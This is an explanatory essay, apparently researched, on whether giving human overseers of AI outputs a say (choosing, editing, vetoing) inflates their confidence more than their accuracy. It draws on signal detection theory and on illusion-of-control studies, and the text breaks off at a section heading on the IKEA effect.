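# Does giving overseers a say inflate their confidence more than their accuracy?

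## The claim, its terms and how to test it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system produces or does and steps in when something is wrong. The overseer, or reviewer, is the person who judges whether an output or action is acceptable. Some laws require oversight. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or health care, so that people can oversee them effectively. Many systems also give overseers a say, which means they can choose among several outputs, edit a draft, question the system, correct it, or approve its steps one at a time. Having a say might help overseers catch errors. It might also make them more confident in their judgments without helping much, and the question is which effect is larger.

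Suppose an AI model drafts replies to a doctor's patient messages, and the doctor can change anything before sending them. Some hospitals already work this way. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, and in the real-world pilots clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Suppose the doctor cuts a paragraph, softens a sentence and adds the patient's name, and feels surer of this reply than of one she could only accept or reject, because she has worked on it. She may still have missed that the draft gave the wrong dose. The studies in the review commonly measured how much clinicians changed, using message length and edit distance (the number of changes that turn one text into another), but these measures don't show whether clinicians caught such errors. Clinicians'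 impressions also differed from what was measured, since many felt that the drafts lightened their load while the time they saved was inconsistent.

### Five forms of say and four states of mind

A say is any step that lets the overseer influence the output, the process or the decision. It takes five main forms.

Choosing means picking one of several outputs or adjusting a setting that controls what the system shows. Making or editing means writing part of the output or altering it by hand. Commenting and questioning mean stating a view or asking the system something, and their effect depends on whether a person or the system acts on them. Correcting means telling the system that it is wrong so that it changes its answer or its later behaviour. A doctor who deletes a wrong dose is editing, while one who instructs the model never to propose doses is correcting. Approving or vetoing means giving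 a yes or no that determines whether a step goes ahead, so a verdict that is only logged does not count as having a say.

Any of these can be effective or ineffective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls means of influence that make no relevant difference "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

The forms also differ in how much the overseer can learn from using them. Someone choosing among three drafts can compare them, and a disagreement between two suggests that at least one is wrong. Asking a question may produce a useful answer, but pressing an approval button gives the overseer no new information. Given these differences, there is little reason to expect the same result for all five forms.

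Giving people a say can change four states of mind that people confuse in everyday speech. Perceived control is how much influence the overseer believes they have. Confidence is the overseer's stated probability that their own judgement is right. Trust is the attitude that the AI system is reliable. Satisfaction is how content the overseer is with the process or the result. The doctor might express these, in order, as "I could have changed anything", "I am 92% sure this reply is safe", "the model usually drafts well" and "I like working this way".

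Trust in a model and confidence in the final decision can move in opposite directions. A doctor who has to rewrite half of a model's draft may trust the model less afterwards but be more confident in the reply. Research on algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err, mostly concerns trust and use, so applying its results to confidence would require further evidence. The trust of patients and the public is also separate from doctors' confidence in their own decisions. *Human oversight of AI*, a 2026 essay in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same treatment-planning tool, only one of which has doctors review the plans. Patients may prefer that hospital even if the review improves nothing.

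Of the four, only confidence is on the same scale as accuracy. If a reviewer is 92% sure on average and right 86% of the time, the gap is six percentage points. A trust rating of 5.8 out of 7 can't be compared with accuracy this way. So if a study finds a large rise in trust and a small rise in accuracy, trust has risen "more" only in a loose sense.

### The argument and its rivals

The case for expecting a gap runs as follows.

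1. A say raises perceived control.
2. Perceived control raises the overseer's confidence in their own verdicts.
3. A say adds little information about whether the output is wrong, and draws little extra attention to its flaws.
4. So a say raises confidence more than it raises accuracy.

There is decent evidence that people who can intervene feel in control. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written an opinion statement about social media with an AI that suggested text at the cursor and that the researchers had prompted to take a side. The writers did not notice the AI's influence and felt fully in control because, in principle, they could always edit the text. Yet in logs from 1,291 writing sessions, seeing a suggestion on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished essay, even after accounting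 for text the writers had accepted directly. In an image-editing study, *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), participants were also more comfortable with AI suggestions they could adjust or undo. One did not feel pushed because "I could just remove them again".

Neither study compared people who could edit with people who could not. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of that kind in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, with 762 people browsing a Twitter feed. Some had a slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity but actually shuffled them. Using it modestly raised the estimated probability that a person felt in control, from 8% to 12%.

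The evidence that feeling in control makes people more confident is much weaker. In the Twitter experiment, people who felt more in control were also more satisfied, and a rise of one standard deviation in felt control was associated with double the odds of a high satisfaction score. But being satisfied with a feed is different from being certain about a verdict. The classic support for a link between choice and expected success is the psychologist Ellen Langer's lottery study. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) tested that link in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choice rarely makes people feel likelier to get the outcome they prefer, unless it really does make that outcome likelier. If this result extends to reviewing, having a say could make people feel in charge without making them surer that they are right. It may not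 extend, because a lottery player does no work on the ticket she picks, while the doctor has spent several minutes on her reply.

Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk and derive four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise the risk and to know which action would avert it. They need enough self-control to decide on an action and carry it through, which a sleep-deprived or extremely bored person may lack. And they need fitting intentions, because someone who does not care about the risk will not reduce it. Sterz and colleagues treat these conditions as matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

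A say is primarily causal power. Among the features that help oversight, Sterz and colleagues list intervention options as improving only causal power, and explanations and readable outputs as improving epistemic access. The doctor's freedom to edit lets her fix a wrong dose once she has seen it, but doesn't necessarily help her notice it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer who is to intervene must both understand when action is needed and have the means to act. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The worry here is a little different because it applies even when overseers have that power.

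By the usual definitions of effective oversight, making overseers more confident does not in itself make oversight more effective. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways a person can achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), similarly defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

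There are three good reasons why the argument might fail.

Giving overseers a say may also give them information. Overseers who ask a question learn the answer, and those who change one figure in a plan may notice that the total no longer adds up.

Giving overseers a say may also make them pay closer attention. People who edit have to read closely, and people who expect their veto to count may take more care. Some clinical evidence fits this. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Because this compares raw drafts with reviewed notes, it shows that review works but not how much the editing contributed. *For the record* also reports that omissions are especially hard to spot, since the clinician has to recognise what is absent. Editing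 would probably help least with omissions because it directs attention to what is already written.

The remaining possibility is that having a say only makes people readier to accept or flag outputs, without changing what they know or how careful they are. Someone who has polished a draft may be reluctant to reject it, and someone with a new veto may feel that they ought to use it. Either way, the pattern of mistakes changes, and anyone who counts the mistakes carelessly can misread that change as an improvement or a decline.

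The weak version of the claim is that having a say raises overseers' confidence more than their accuracy. The strong version is that it raises their confidence and leaves their accuracy unchanged. The premises support only the weak version, because even a little information can improve accuracy. The weak version does not by itself imply that anyone becomes overconfident, since that also depends on how confident and accurate they were to begin with. For example, a reviewer might be right 84% of the time and 80% sure without a say, and right 86% of the time and 86% sure with one. Their confidence has risen by six points and their accuracy by two, and the two now match.

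### Measuring detection and confidence

The percentage of correct verdicts, the obvious measure of a reviewer, has a serious defect because it combines the ability to tell wrong outputs from sound ones with the readiness to flag outputs. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, was built to separate the two. It assumes that evidence is noisy, so some sound outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each output looks and flags those that pass some cut-off. Ability is how well these impressions separate wrong outputs from sound ones, and readiness to flag is where the reviewer puts the cut-off.

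Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this framework to people overseeing AI. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors, and they count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. They distinguish sensitivity, how well people can detect errors, from response bias, their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. The framework is straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs. Before it can be used to score how well reviewers detect unfair outputs, somebody has to choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no fact about which outputs are unfair.

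Two proportions are enough for the basic measures. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake. Sensitivity and criterion are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from sound ones, and higher values mean better separation. A positive c means the reviewer wants strong evidence before flagging an output, while a negative c means the reviewer flags readily. The sign convention for c and the definition of a hit vary between studies, so readers should check both before comparing results.

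The entry on signal detection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why percent correct misleads. Two people take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, for a score of 84%. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, for a score of 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, which means their memories are equally good but the second person says "old" more often.

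The entry's other practical advice also applies to AI review. A test must include both wrong and sound outputs, because an audit of only wrong outputs cannot distinguish an accurate reviewer from one who flags everything. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 have no z value, so the analyst replaces a hit rate of 1 with (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of wrong outputs, and a false-alarm rate of 0 with 0.5/N, where N is the number of sound outputs. The measure d′ is fully independent of the cut-off only if impressions of wrong and sound outputs vary equally. If that is doubtful, researchers can use graded confidence ratings to plot hits against false alarms at many cut-offs and take the area under the curve.

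An interface can change people's criterion without changing their sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI help. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation from a model that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A further group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed between the groups. But all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their c fell by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.34 with the explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. The group with tools but no recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as people working alone. A "hit" meant spotting a theme, so the result does not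 show how well people catch an AI's errors, but it does show that a study reporting only accuracy could miss a real change in how people judge. The exploration tools gave people one form of say, but did not cancel the recommendation's effect.

No criterion is correct in itself. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the same theory to score job candidates who check AI-assisted work, and the best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the standard result is:

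best c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

When errors are rare, the reviewer should demand more evidence. When a missed error is expensive, less.

Confidence needs its own measures. Let pᵢ be the reviewer's stated probability that verdict i is right, and let oᵢ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is not. Then, for N verdicts:

Overconfidence = mean of pᵢ − mean of oᵢ

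Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|

A negative value on the first line means underconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better, and it reflects both accuracy and how well confidence matches accuracy. To calculate the expected calibration error, the analyst sorts verdicts into bins b by stated confidence (all those between 80% and 90%, say), finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by n_b, the number of verdicts in the bin. This error measures how far confidence is off, but not in which direction.

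### A worked example

In an invented example, a system produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Two comparable reviewers judge all 100, but only one has a say. To keep the arithmetic simple, each reviewer states a single confidence level that applies to all of their own verdicts.

| | Without a say | With a say |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (of 20) | 12 | 10 |
| Sound outputs flagged (of 80) | 8 | 4 |
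| Hit rate H | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Percent correct | 84% | 86% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.53 | 1.64 |
| Criterion c | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 92% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −4 points | +6 points |
| Brier score | 0.136 | 0.124 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Percent correct alone is a misleading measure of whether the say helped, because it can rise while the reviewer catches fewer errors. The reviewer with a say made 14 mistakes instead of 16. False alarms fell from eight to four, but missed errors rose from eight to ten. Because most outputs are sound, a reviewer can improve the percentage just by flagging less. One who approved all 100 outputs would score 80% and catch no errors.

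Sensitivity (d′) rose slightly, so the reviewer with a say was, if anything, a little better at telling wrong outputs from sound ones. They caught fewer wrong outputs because they used a stricter criterion for flagging. With the new d′ and the old criterion, they would have flagged about 12.4 of the 20 wrong outputs on average, instead of 10.

Whether the change is bad depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally harmful, the best criterion for the second reviewer is about 0.84, almost exactly the one they use. Once a miss is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm, the first reviewer does less total harm. If it is five times as harmful, the best criterion for either reviewer is about −0.14. Both then flag far too little, and the second reviewer, who has a say, is further off. Missing a wrong dose in a message to a patient is surely much more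 harmful than a false alarm.

Confidence went from four points too low to six points too high. The weak claim holds, since confidence rose by 12 points and accuracy by two. The strong claim fails on both percent correct and d′, though performance got worse if what matters most is the share of errors caught. The Brier score improved because the small gain in accuracy outweighed the worse calibration, so the result would look like a success in a study that reported only that score.

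Some of the extra confidence might be justified. In signal detection theory, confidence reflects the strength of the evidence, so a reviewer is surest about outputs that fall far from the cut-off. A stricter cut-off for flagging lies further from most of the sound outputs, which makes them easier to approve. Mean confidence can therefore rise just because the cut-off has changed, without any illusion of control. An experimenter who wants to attribute the rise to that illusion has to rule this out, for instance by comparing confidence separately for outputs that reviewers flagged and outputs that they approved.

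### A minimal fair test

Researchers could test the claim by randomly assigning reviewers to one of three groups. The first group gets a real say. The second follows the same steps and believes its input counts, but that input changes nothing that affects correctness. The third only reads and judges. All three groups see the same outputs, and the researchers know which are wrong because they either checked them against an answer key or planted the errors themselves, as some organisations do when they monitor their own reviewers. After each verdict, and before any feedback, reviewers state the probability that they are right.

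If confidence rises as much with the ineffective say as with the real one, and neither group detects errors better than the readers, the feeling of influence is the likely source of the added confidence. If d′ rises in both groups, having a say probably makes people look harder. If d′ rises only with the real say, the influence itself improves detection. If c changes but d′ does not, people have only become more ready to accept or to flag. Asking about perceived control as well would let researchers check its link to confidence, which is the weakest part of the argument.

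Hsu and colleagues provide a good model for the random assignment. They gave participants no setting, a working slider, a shuffling slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads, and measured felt control and satisfaction separately. An earlier study had found that a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues reported a difference of at most about 0.13 points between any two conditions. One reason is that only 28% of the people with the shuffling slider used it. Likewise, if most reviewers in an oversight study ignore the edit box, the average effect of having one will be small. Comparing only those who used it with everyone else would lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who choose to edit may already be more careful or more confident.

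Keeping information equal is hard because a reviewer who questions a system gets answers that a plain reader lacks. One solution is to pair each questioner with a reader who sees the same questions and answers, so that any difference between them comes from the asking. Descriptions of the system also have to match, as an experiment in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) shows. In it, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes offered suggestions with planted grammar or spelling mistakes. Everyone could request, accept, reject and edit suggestions. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it works. The people who got the fuller explanation found the assistant easier to use and left more errors in their letters. Both groups had the same say, so if a study gave people a say and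 an explanation together, researchers could not tell which had made them careless.

Editing complicates the test because it changes the output that the researchers scored. The reviewer may have removed an error without mentioning it, or introduced a new one. A fair test therefore has to record which errors the reviewer noticed in the original and separately count the errors left in the final version. For the ineffective condition, researchers could restrict edits to features that don't affect whether the content is right, such as tone or layout.

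In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice for regulators between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources in each setting where people oversee AI. A checklist can confirm that a doctor is able to edit a draft, but not whether she catches more errors as a result.

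Small samples are a particular problem for testing the strong claim. With 20 wrong outputs and 80 sound ones, one reviewer's d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.35, three times the difference between the two reviewers in the example. A study would need about 160 reviewers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if all reviewers were equally skilled. Far fewer reviewers would usually be enough to detect a 12-point rise in confidence. Small studies will therefore tend to report that confidence rose and accuracy did not, even if accuracy improved a little. They can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In Rismani and colleagues' pilot with eight people, 22% of the suggestions accepted by those given the basic video contained errors, against 11% for those given the fuller explanation. In the main study, people given the fuller explanation tended to accept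 more of the flawed suggestions.

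## Choosing and the illusion of control

Choosing is the simplest way to have a say. Someone who picks one of three drafts hasn't worked on or corrected any of them. If choosing alone made people surer of a good outcome, that would support the weakest step in the argument, from feeling in control to feeling confident. For decades most psychologists believed that choosing had this effect, largely because of an experiment Ellen Langer published in 1975.

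### Langer's lottery

Langer sold lottery tickets at $1 each to 53 office workers. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Each buyer kept one card, and its duplicate went into a box for the draw. According to Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, 27 workers chose their card from an array and the experimenter handed the other 26 theirs. The experimenter matched each handed-out card to one that a chooser had picked, so both groups held the same players.

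The winner would take the whole $53. A few days after the sale, shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked each worker on a pretext how much they would want for their ticket. Workers who had chosen their tickets asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996) report in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets* that ten of the choosers and five of the others at first refused to sell at all.

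Langer called the cause an illusion of control, an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Choosing usually helps. For example, a shopper who picks her own tomatoes can get better ones than the vendor would have given her. Langer thought people carry this expectation over to lotteries, where choosing can't improve their chances.

In another experiment in the same paper, Langer varied people's involvement instead of their choice. Some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over successive days, while others learned all three at once. Those who learned them gradually were more confident of winning. When Langer offered to swap their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds, 64% of them kept the original, compared with 32% of the others. This experiment may be closer than the famous choice experiment to the situation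 of a reviewer who spends several minutes editing a draft.

### What a resale price measures

The workers selling tickets back to Langer named a price but not a probability of winning. We can infer a probability from the price only if we assume that sellers asked for exactly what they expected the ticket to pay on average. On that assumption, workers who chose their tickets thought they had a 16% chance of winning the $53, and those who didn't thought they had nearly 4%. Everyone's real chance was just under 2%, so even the workers who chose nothing would have believed they were twice as likely to win as they were. It is more plausible that the prices reflected something besides probability.

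Klusowski, Small and Simmons, whose 17 experiments are the largest test of whether choosing creates an illusion of control, suggest two other possible reasons why people are more reluctant to sell a lottery ticket they picked. The first is that they like the ticket more. If a worker picks the card of his favourite player, giving the same card to a worker in the other group does not remove this difference, because the second worker gets somebody else's favourite. The second reason is regret. It would be painful to sell a ticket and see it win, and probably more so for someone who had picked it.

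Bar-Hillel and Neter found that people can refuse to trade a lottery ticket even when they don't think it has a better chance of winning. They gave 61 engineering students numbered tickets and offered each a chocolate truffle for swapping with a classmate. Forty-nine students (80%) said the two tickets were equally likely to win, but only 25 (41%) would swap. Of the 36 who refused, five thought their own ticket had the better chance and four thought it had the worse one. When the researchers offered students a similar swap of pens, more than 90% agreed.

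Regret seemed the natural explanation, so in two further experiments Bar-Hillel and Neter varied whether students would find out that a ticket they had given up had won. It made no consistent difference, even when the surrendered tickets left the lottery and so could not win. The students may have dreaded trading and then losing, whatever happened to the old ticket. None of them had chosen their tickets, so these experiments cannot explain the gap between Langer's two groups. But they do show that most people who refuse to trade a ticket don't think it is more likely to win. Similarly, a doctor who won't give up the draft she picked may simply like it, so a researcher who wants to know how sure she is that it is safe has to ask her for a probability.

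### Attempts to repeat the result

The lottery result also proved hard to reproduce. Clark and Wohl describe early experiments with coin tosses and dice in which Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to find Langer's effects on confidence ratings and bets. In 1995 Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber tried to replicate the lottery effect in four experiments, and none succeeded. They suggested that the two positive reports then in the literature might reflect "a reporting bias of positive findings in a sea of unreported failures" (quoted in Andrew Gelman, *the illusion of the illusion of control*, 2015). They also allowed that the effect might be real but appear only under some unknown combination of conditions.

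One of the two positive reports was Langer's own. The other came from Nichols, Stich and Leslie, who had repeated her lottery for a study of how people predict each other's behaviour. They defended their report in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995), noting that their participants and Langer's were American while Kühberger's were presumably Austrian, and that Americans may be more inclined to credit outcomes to individuals.

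Nichols and colleagues also cited a 1975 experiment by Wortman. Participants put a red and a blue marble into a coffee can, knowing which colour stood for the prize they wanted. Either the participant or the experimenter then drew one without looking. People who drew their own marble felt they had more influence over its colour. This is good evidence for the first premise of the argument about overseers, that choice raises perceived control. It doesn't establish the second premise, because the result was about felt influence, not the expected chance of getting the better prize.

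Economists have looked for the illusion in decisions with real money. In *Click‘n’Roll* (2016), Filippin and Crosetto had 331 people in Jena, Germany, play a game with 100 boxes, one of which held a bomb. Each box collected paid ten cents, but anyone who collected the bomb lost everything. After the player stopped collecting, two dice determined which box held the bomb. In the basic version, the computer collected a box every second until the player pressed stop, and an experimenter rolled the dice. Some players rolled the dice themselves, either with or without extra time to get used to them. Others clicked to collect each box.

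None of this changed how players behaved or what they believed. The average number of boxes collected ranged from 47 to 50 across the four groups, with no reliable difference. In every group, players put their chance of winning at between 51% and 52% on average, close to the true odds. Players in all four groups chose how many boxes to collect, so the experiment tested the effect of taking a more active part but not the effect of having a choice at all.

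Filippin and Crosetto suspect that the illusion of control disappears when money is at stake, since a 1996 meta-analysis by Presson and Benassi found robust effects in the psychology literature, where payment is less common. Experiments by Klusowski and colleagues make that explanation less likely, because they found no effect of choice either with 20-cent bonuses or when people only imagined choosing a chocolate.

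### Choice as a sign of what people already believe

Their first nine experiments compared people who chose among equivalent options with people who received one at random. In one, 794 people played a lottery with the numbers 1 to 6. Each person either picked three numbers or got three from the computer, then rated how likely they felt they were to win. In another, people could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and a winning bet paid six times the stake. Neither the ratings nor the bets differed between the two groups.

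After finding no illusion of control in eleven experiments, the researchers asked for probabilities directly. Participants saw two, three or four identical boxes, one of which held a $1 bonus, and estimated the chance that theirs held it. This time, those who had chosen their box gave higher estimates than those who had not. The table shows results from five of the experiments.

| Task | Measure | Chose | Received at random |
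|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers out of six | Felt likelihood of winning (1–9) | 5.49 | 5.45 |
| One number out of six | Bet, out of $0.50 | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| One box out of two | Stated chance of winning | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| One box out of three | Stated chance of winning | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| One box out of four | Stated chance of winning | 28.1% | 25.7% |

The gaps for the boxes are small, two to four percentage points, and came from a minority of participants. Between 76% and 85% of participants estimated their own box's chance exactly right.

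Klusowski and colleagues argue that even these gaps need not come from choosing. Some people believe from the start that one box is luckier, perhaps the middle one. They take it if they can choose and report a high chance of winning, but most of them get a different box if the computer assigns one. If a quarter of participants think a certain box out of three has a 50% chance, and everyone else thinks the boxes are equal, choosers will report 37.5% on average and those assigned a box 33.3%, though nobody has changed their mind.

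Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking about every box, and by asking some people before they have one. Klusowski and colleagues did this in their last two experiments, with about 600 people each. Of the people asked before any selection, 33% in the first of these experiments and 26% in the second gave the boxes unequal chances, despite instructions that all were equally likely to win. If choosing creates an illusion, the chance people give their favourite box should be highest after a choice. Choosing did not raise it in either experiment. In the first, it averaged 39.9% before any selection, 38.4% after a choice and 39.7% after a random assignment. In the second, the figures were 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%.

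Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people, to test Klusowski and colleagues' finding rather than rerun Langer's lottery. Of those who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave the three boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2% of those who had got one at random and 20.7% of those who answered before either. Their statistical analysis can measure evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence. In the comparison between choosers and people with a random box, the evidence favoured no effect by a factor of 50.

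Superstition was a much better predictor. People who believed in things like fate, horoscopes and lucky numbers were more likely to think the boxes were unequal. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that their task took little effort and that people played it only once, so choice might still have some influence in a longer or more absorbing task.

In contrast, Wohl and Enzle found in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and think they were more likely to win. Wohl later objected, with Clark, that Klusowski and colleagues may have tested a straw man. Real lottery players choose birthdays because those numbers feel special, and avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they wrongly think it less likely to come up. On this view, choice still matters because it lets people act on their magical beliefs. This is a fair account of gambling, but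 it implies that the belief comes first and choosing does not produce it, which is the point that matters for oversight.

The same selection can make a reviewer overconfident without any illusion of control. Klusowski and colleagues cite Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018), who found that people who choose under uncertainty end up too optimistic because they pick the options they already overestimate. Suppose a doctor has three drafts, each with an 80% chance of being safe, and her impressions of them scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of five points. If she approves the draft that looks best and takes her impression at face value, she will on average think it is about 84% likely to be safe, which is four points too high, because the highest of three impressions lies about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

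The drafts would normally differ in quality. If their real chances of being safe also vary with a standard deviation of five points, the draft she picks will look about six points safer than the average draft but actually be about three points safer. Choosing then raises her confidence twice as much as it raises the quality of the reply, which fits the weak version of the claim. But she makes this mistake because she doesn't allow for the noise in her own impressions, not because she feels in control. A researcher could check this by asking the doctor how safe each draft looks before she knows whether she will get to choose.

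### When the control is real

A reviewer's choices, unlike a lottery player's, usually make some difference. Klusowski and colleagues also tested choices that gave people real control. In one lottery, the chance of winning rose from 10% for the number 1 to 60% for the number 6, in steps of 10 points. Choosers could take the 6, while people given a random number had a 35% chance on average. Choosers bet 25 of their 50 cents, and the others bet 20. When every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

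Klusowski and colleagues ran this experiment to show that bets change when choice really helps, and they did. But an advantage of up to 25 percentage points changed the average bet by only five cents. Bets are therefore an insensitive measure of an illusion of two or three points, and the experiments in which participants estimated probabilities deserve more weight.

A companion experiment used pictures of chocolates. When labels showed the flavours, people who could choose expected to enjoy their chocolate much more than people who would get one at random, 7.84 against 6.04 on a nine-point scale. Without labels, the figures were 6.37 and 6.19, too close to distinguish. A doctor choosing between drafts can compare their tone, as people could compare the labelled flavours, but a wrong dose that she hasn't noticed is like an unlabelled flavour.

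People also misjudge their control when they have some. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, propose that people simply estimate their control imperfectly. Collins (2016) describes one of their tasks in *The illusion of the illusion of control*. Participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. Participants overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it correctly at 100%. People with no control can only err by overestimating it, so experiments that use only lotteries and dummy buttons will show an illusion of control even if people have no general tendency to overestimate their control.

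This paper's results call for some care. Other researchers have alleged that Gino fabricated data in other work, which she denies. Some of her collaborators then began to document who had handled the data in their joint papers. On Many Co-Authors' page for *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files. He also reports that a direct replication of the second of the paper's three studies largely reproduced the original results.

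A simple formula captures most of the pattern:

believed control = m + s × (real control − m)

Here m is a middling level that people drift towards when they are unsure, and s, between 0 and 1, is how closely their beliefs follow the facts. With invented values of 50% for m and 0.6 for s, a reviewer whose veto stops 90% of the outputs she rejects will believe that it stops 74%. A reviewer whose veto stops nothing will believe that it stops 20%. Their vetoes differ by 90 percentage points, but their beliefs differ by 54.

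So if perceived control feeds confidence, a useless veto should inflate confidence more, relative to the power it gives, than one that works. The reviewer with the working veto underrates it, so she may not use it, or may look less hard for errors because she doubts that rejecting an output will achieve much. That could lower her accuracy, but it does not imply that she is underconfident in her verdicts, since she can be sure that a dose is wrong and still doubt that anyone will act on her rejection. The formula also fails at the top of the scale, where people judged their control correctly, and a software veto that always blocks the output belongs there. The prediction that she underrates her veto fits better where a rejection usually holds but a colleague or a later step sometimes reverses it.

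### Satisfaction and attachment

Believing that one has control can change how one feels. Clark and Wohl describe a study of patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can provoke intense anxiety. Giving patients a dial that supposedly reduced the gas lowered their anxiety and panic symptoms, although the dial did nothing. Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels. The machine has already determined the result by the time the reels are turning, but many gamblers who win after pressing the button feel strongly that they caused the win.

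It is less clear whether dummy controls also make people more satisfied with a product. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used interviews and an online experiment to study settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves. A reviewer who does the same could keep trusting a broken control and blame her own use of it.

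Vaccaro also worked on the later Twitter experiment, and Hsu and colleagues count its much weaker result as a further objection to putting placebo controls in social media. Klusowski and colleagues also found little effect of choice when they had people eat one of four identical-looking chocolates. Those who chose their chocolate rated their satisfaction at 7.11 out of 9, and those given one at random rated it at 7.00, which was not a reliable difference. In a third group, which could either choose a chocolate or have one picked at random, 69% opted for the random pick. Filippin and Crosetto cite a similar result from an investment game by Charness and Gneezy, where 68% of players preferred to roll the die themselves if it was free but only 9% did so when it cost 5% of their money.

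It is harder to tell whether choosing makes people more attached to what they chose. Langer's choosers wanted more than four times as much for their tickets as the others did, which is far larger than any effect of choice on stated probability. Nichols and colleagues also found a difference in prices, but Kühberger and colleagues looked for one four times and found none. If the effect is real, liking and regret could produce it without anyone misjudging the odds. A reviewer attached to a draft she chose would probably need stronger evidence before flagging it, even if she were no surer that it was safe.

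If reviewers who pick from several drafts turn out to be ten points more confident than reviewers who receive one, choosing alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause. They may have learned something by comparing the drafts, or picked the one they already overrated. Reviewers who rewrite a draft differ because they have put work into it, and people tend to value things more when they have helped to make them (the IKEA effect).

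## Building something and the IKEA effect

The IKEA effect is people's tendency to value things more when they have assembled them themselves, as buyers of IKEA furniture usually must. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named the effect in *The IKEA Effect* and tested it with storage boxes, origami and Lego. If it extends to text, a doctor who has rewritten an AI model's draft may think better of the reply than it deserves. But the experiments measured what people would pay for an object, not whether they would notice an error such as a wrong dose.

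### Boxes, cranes and Lego

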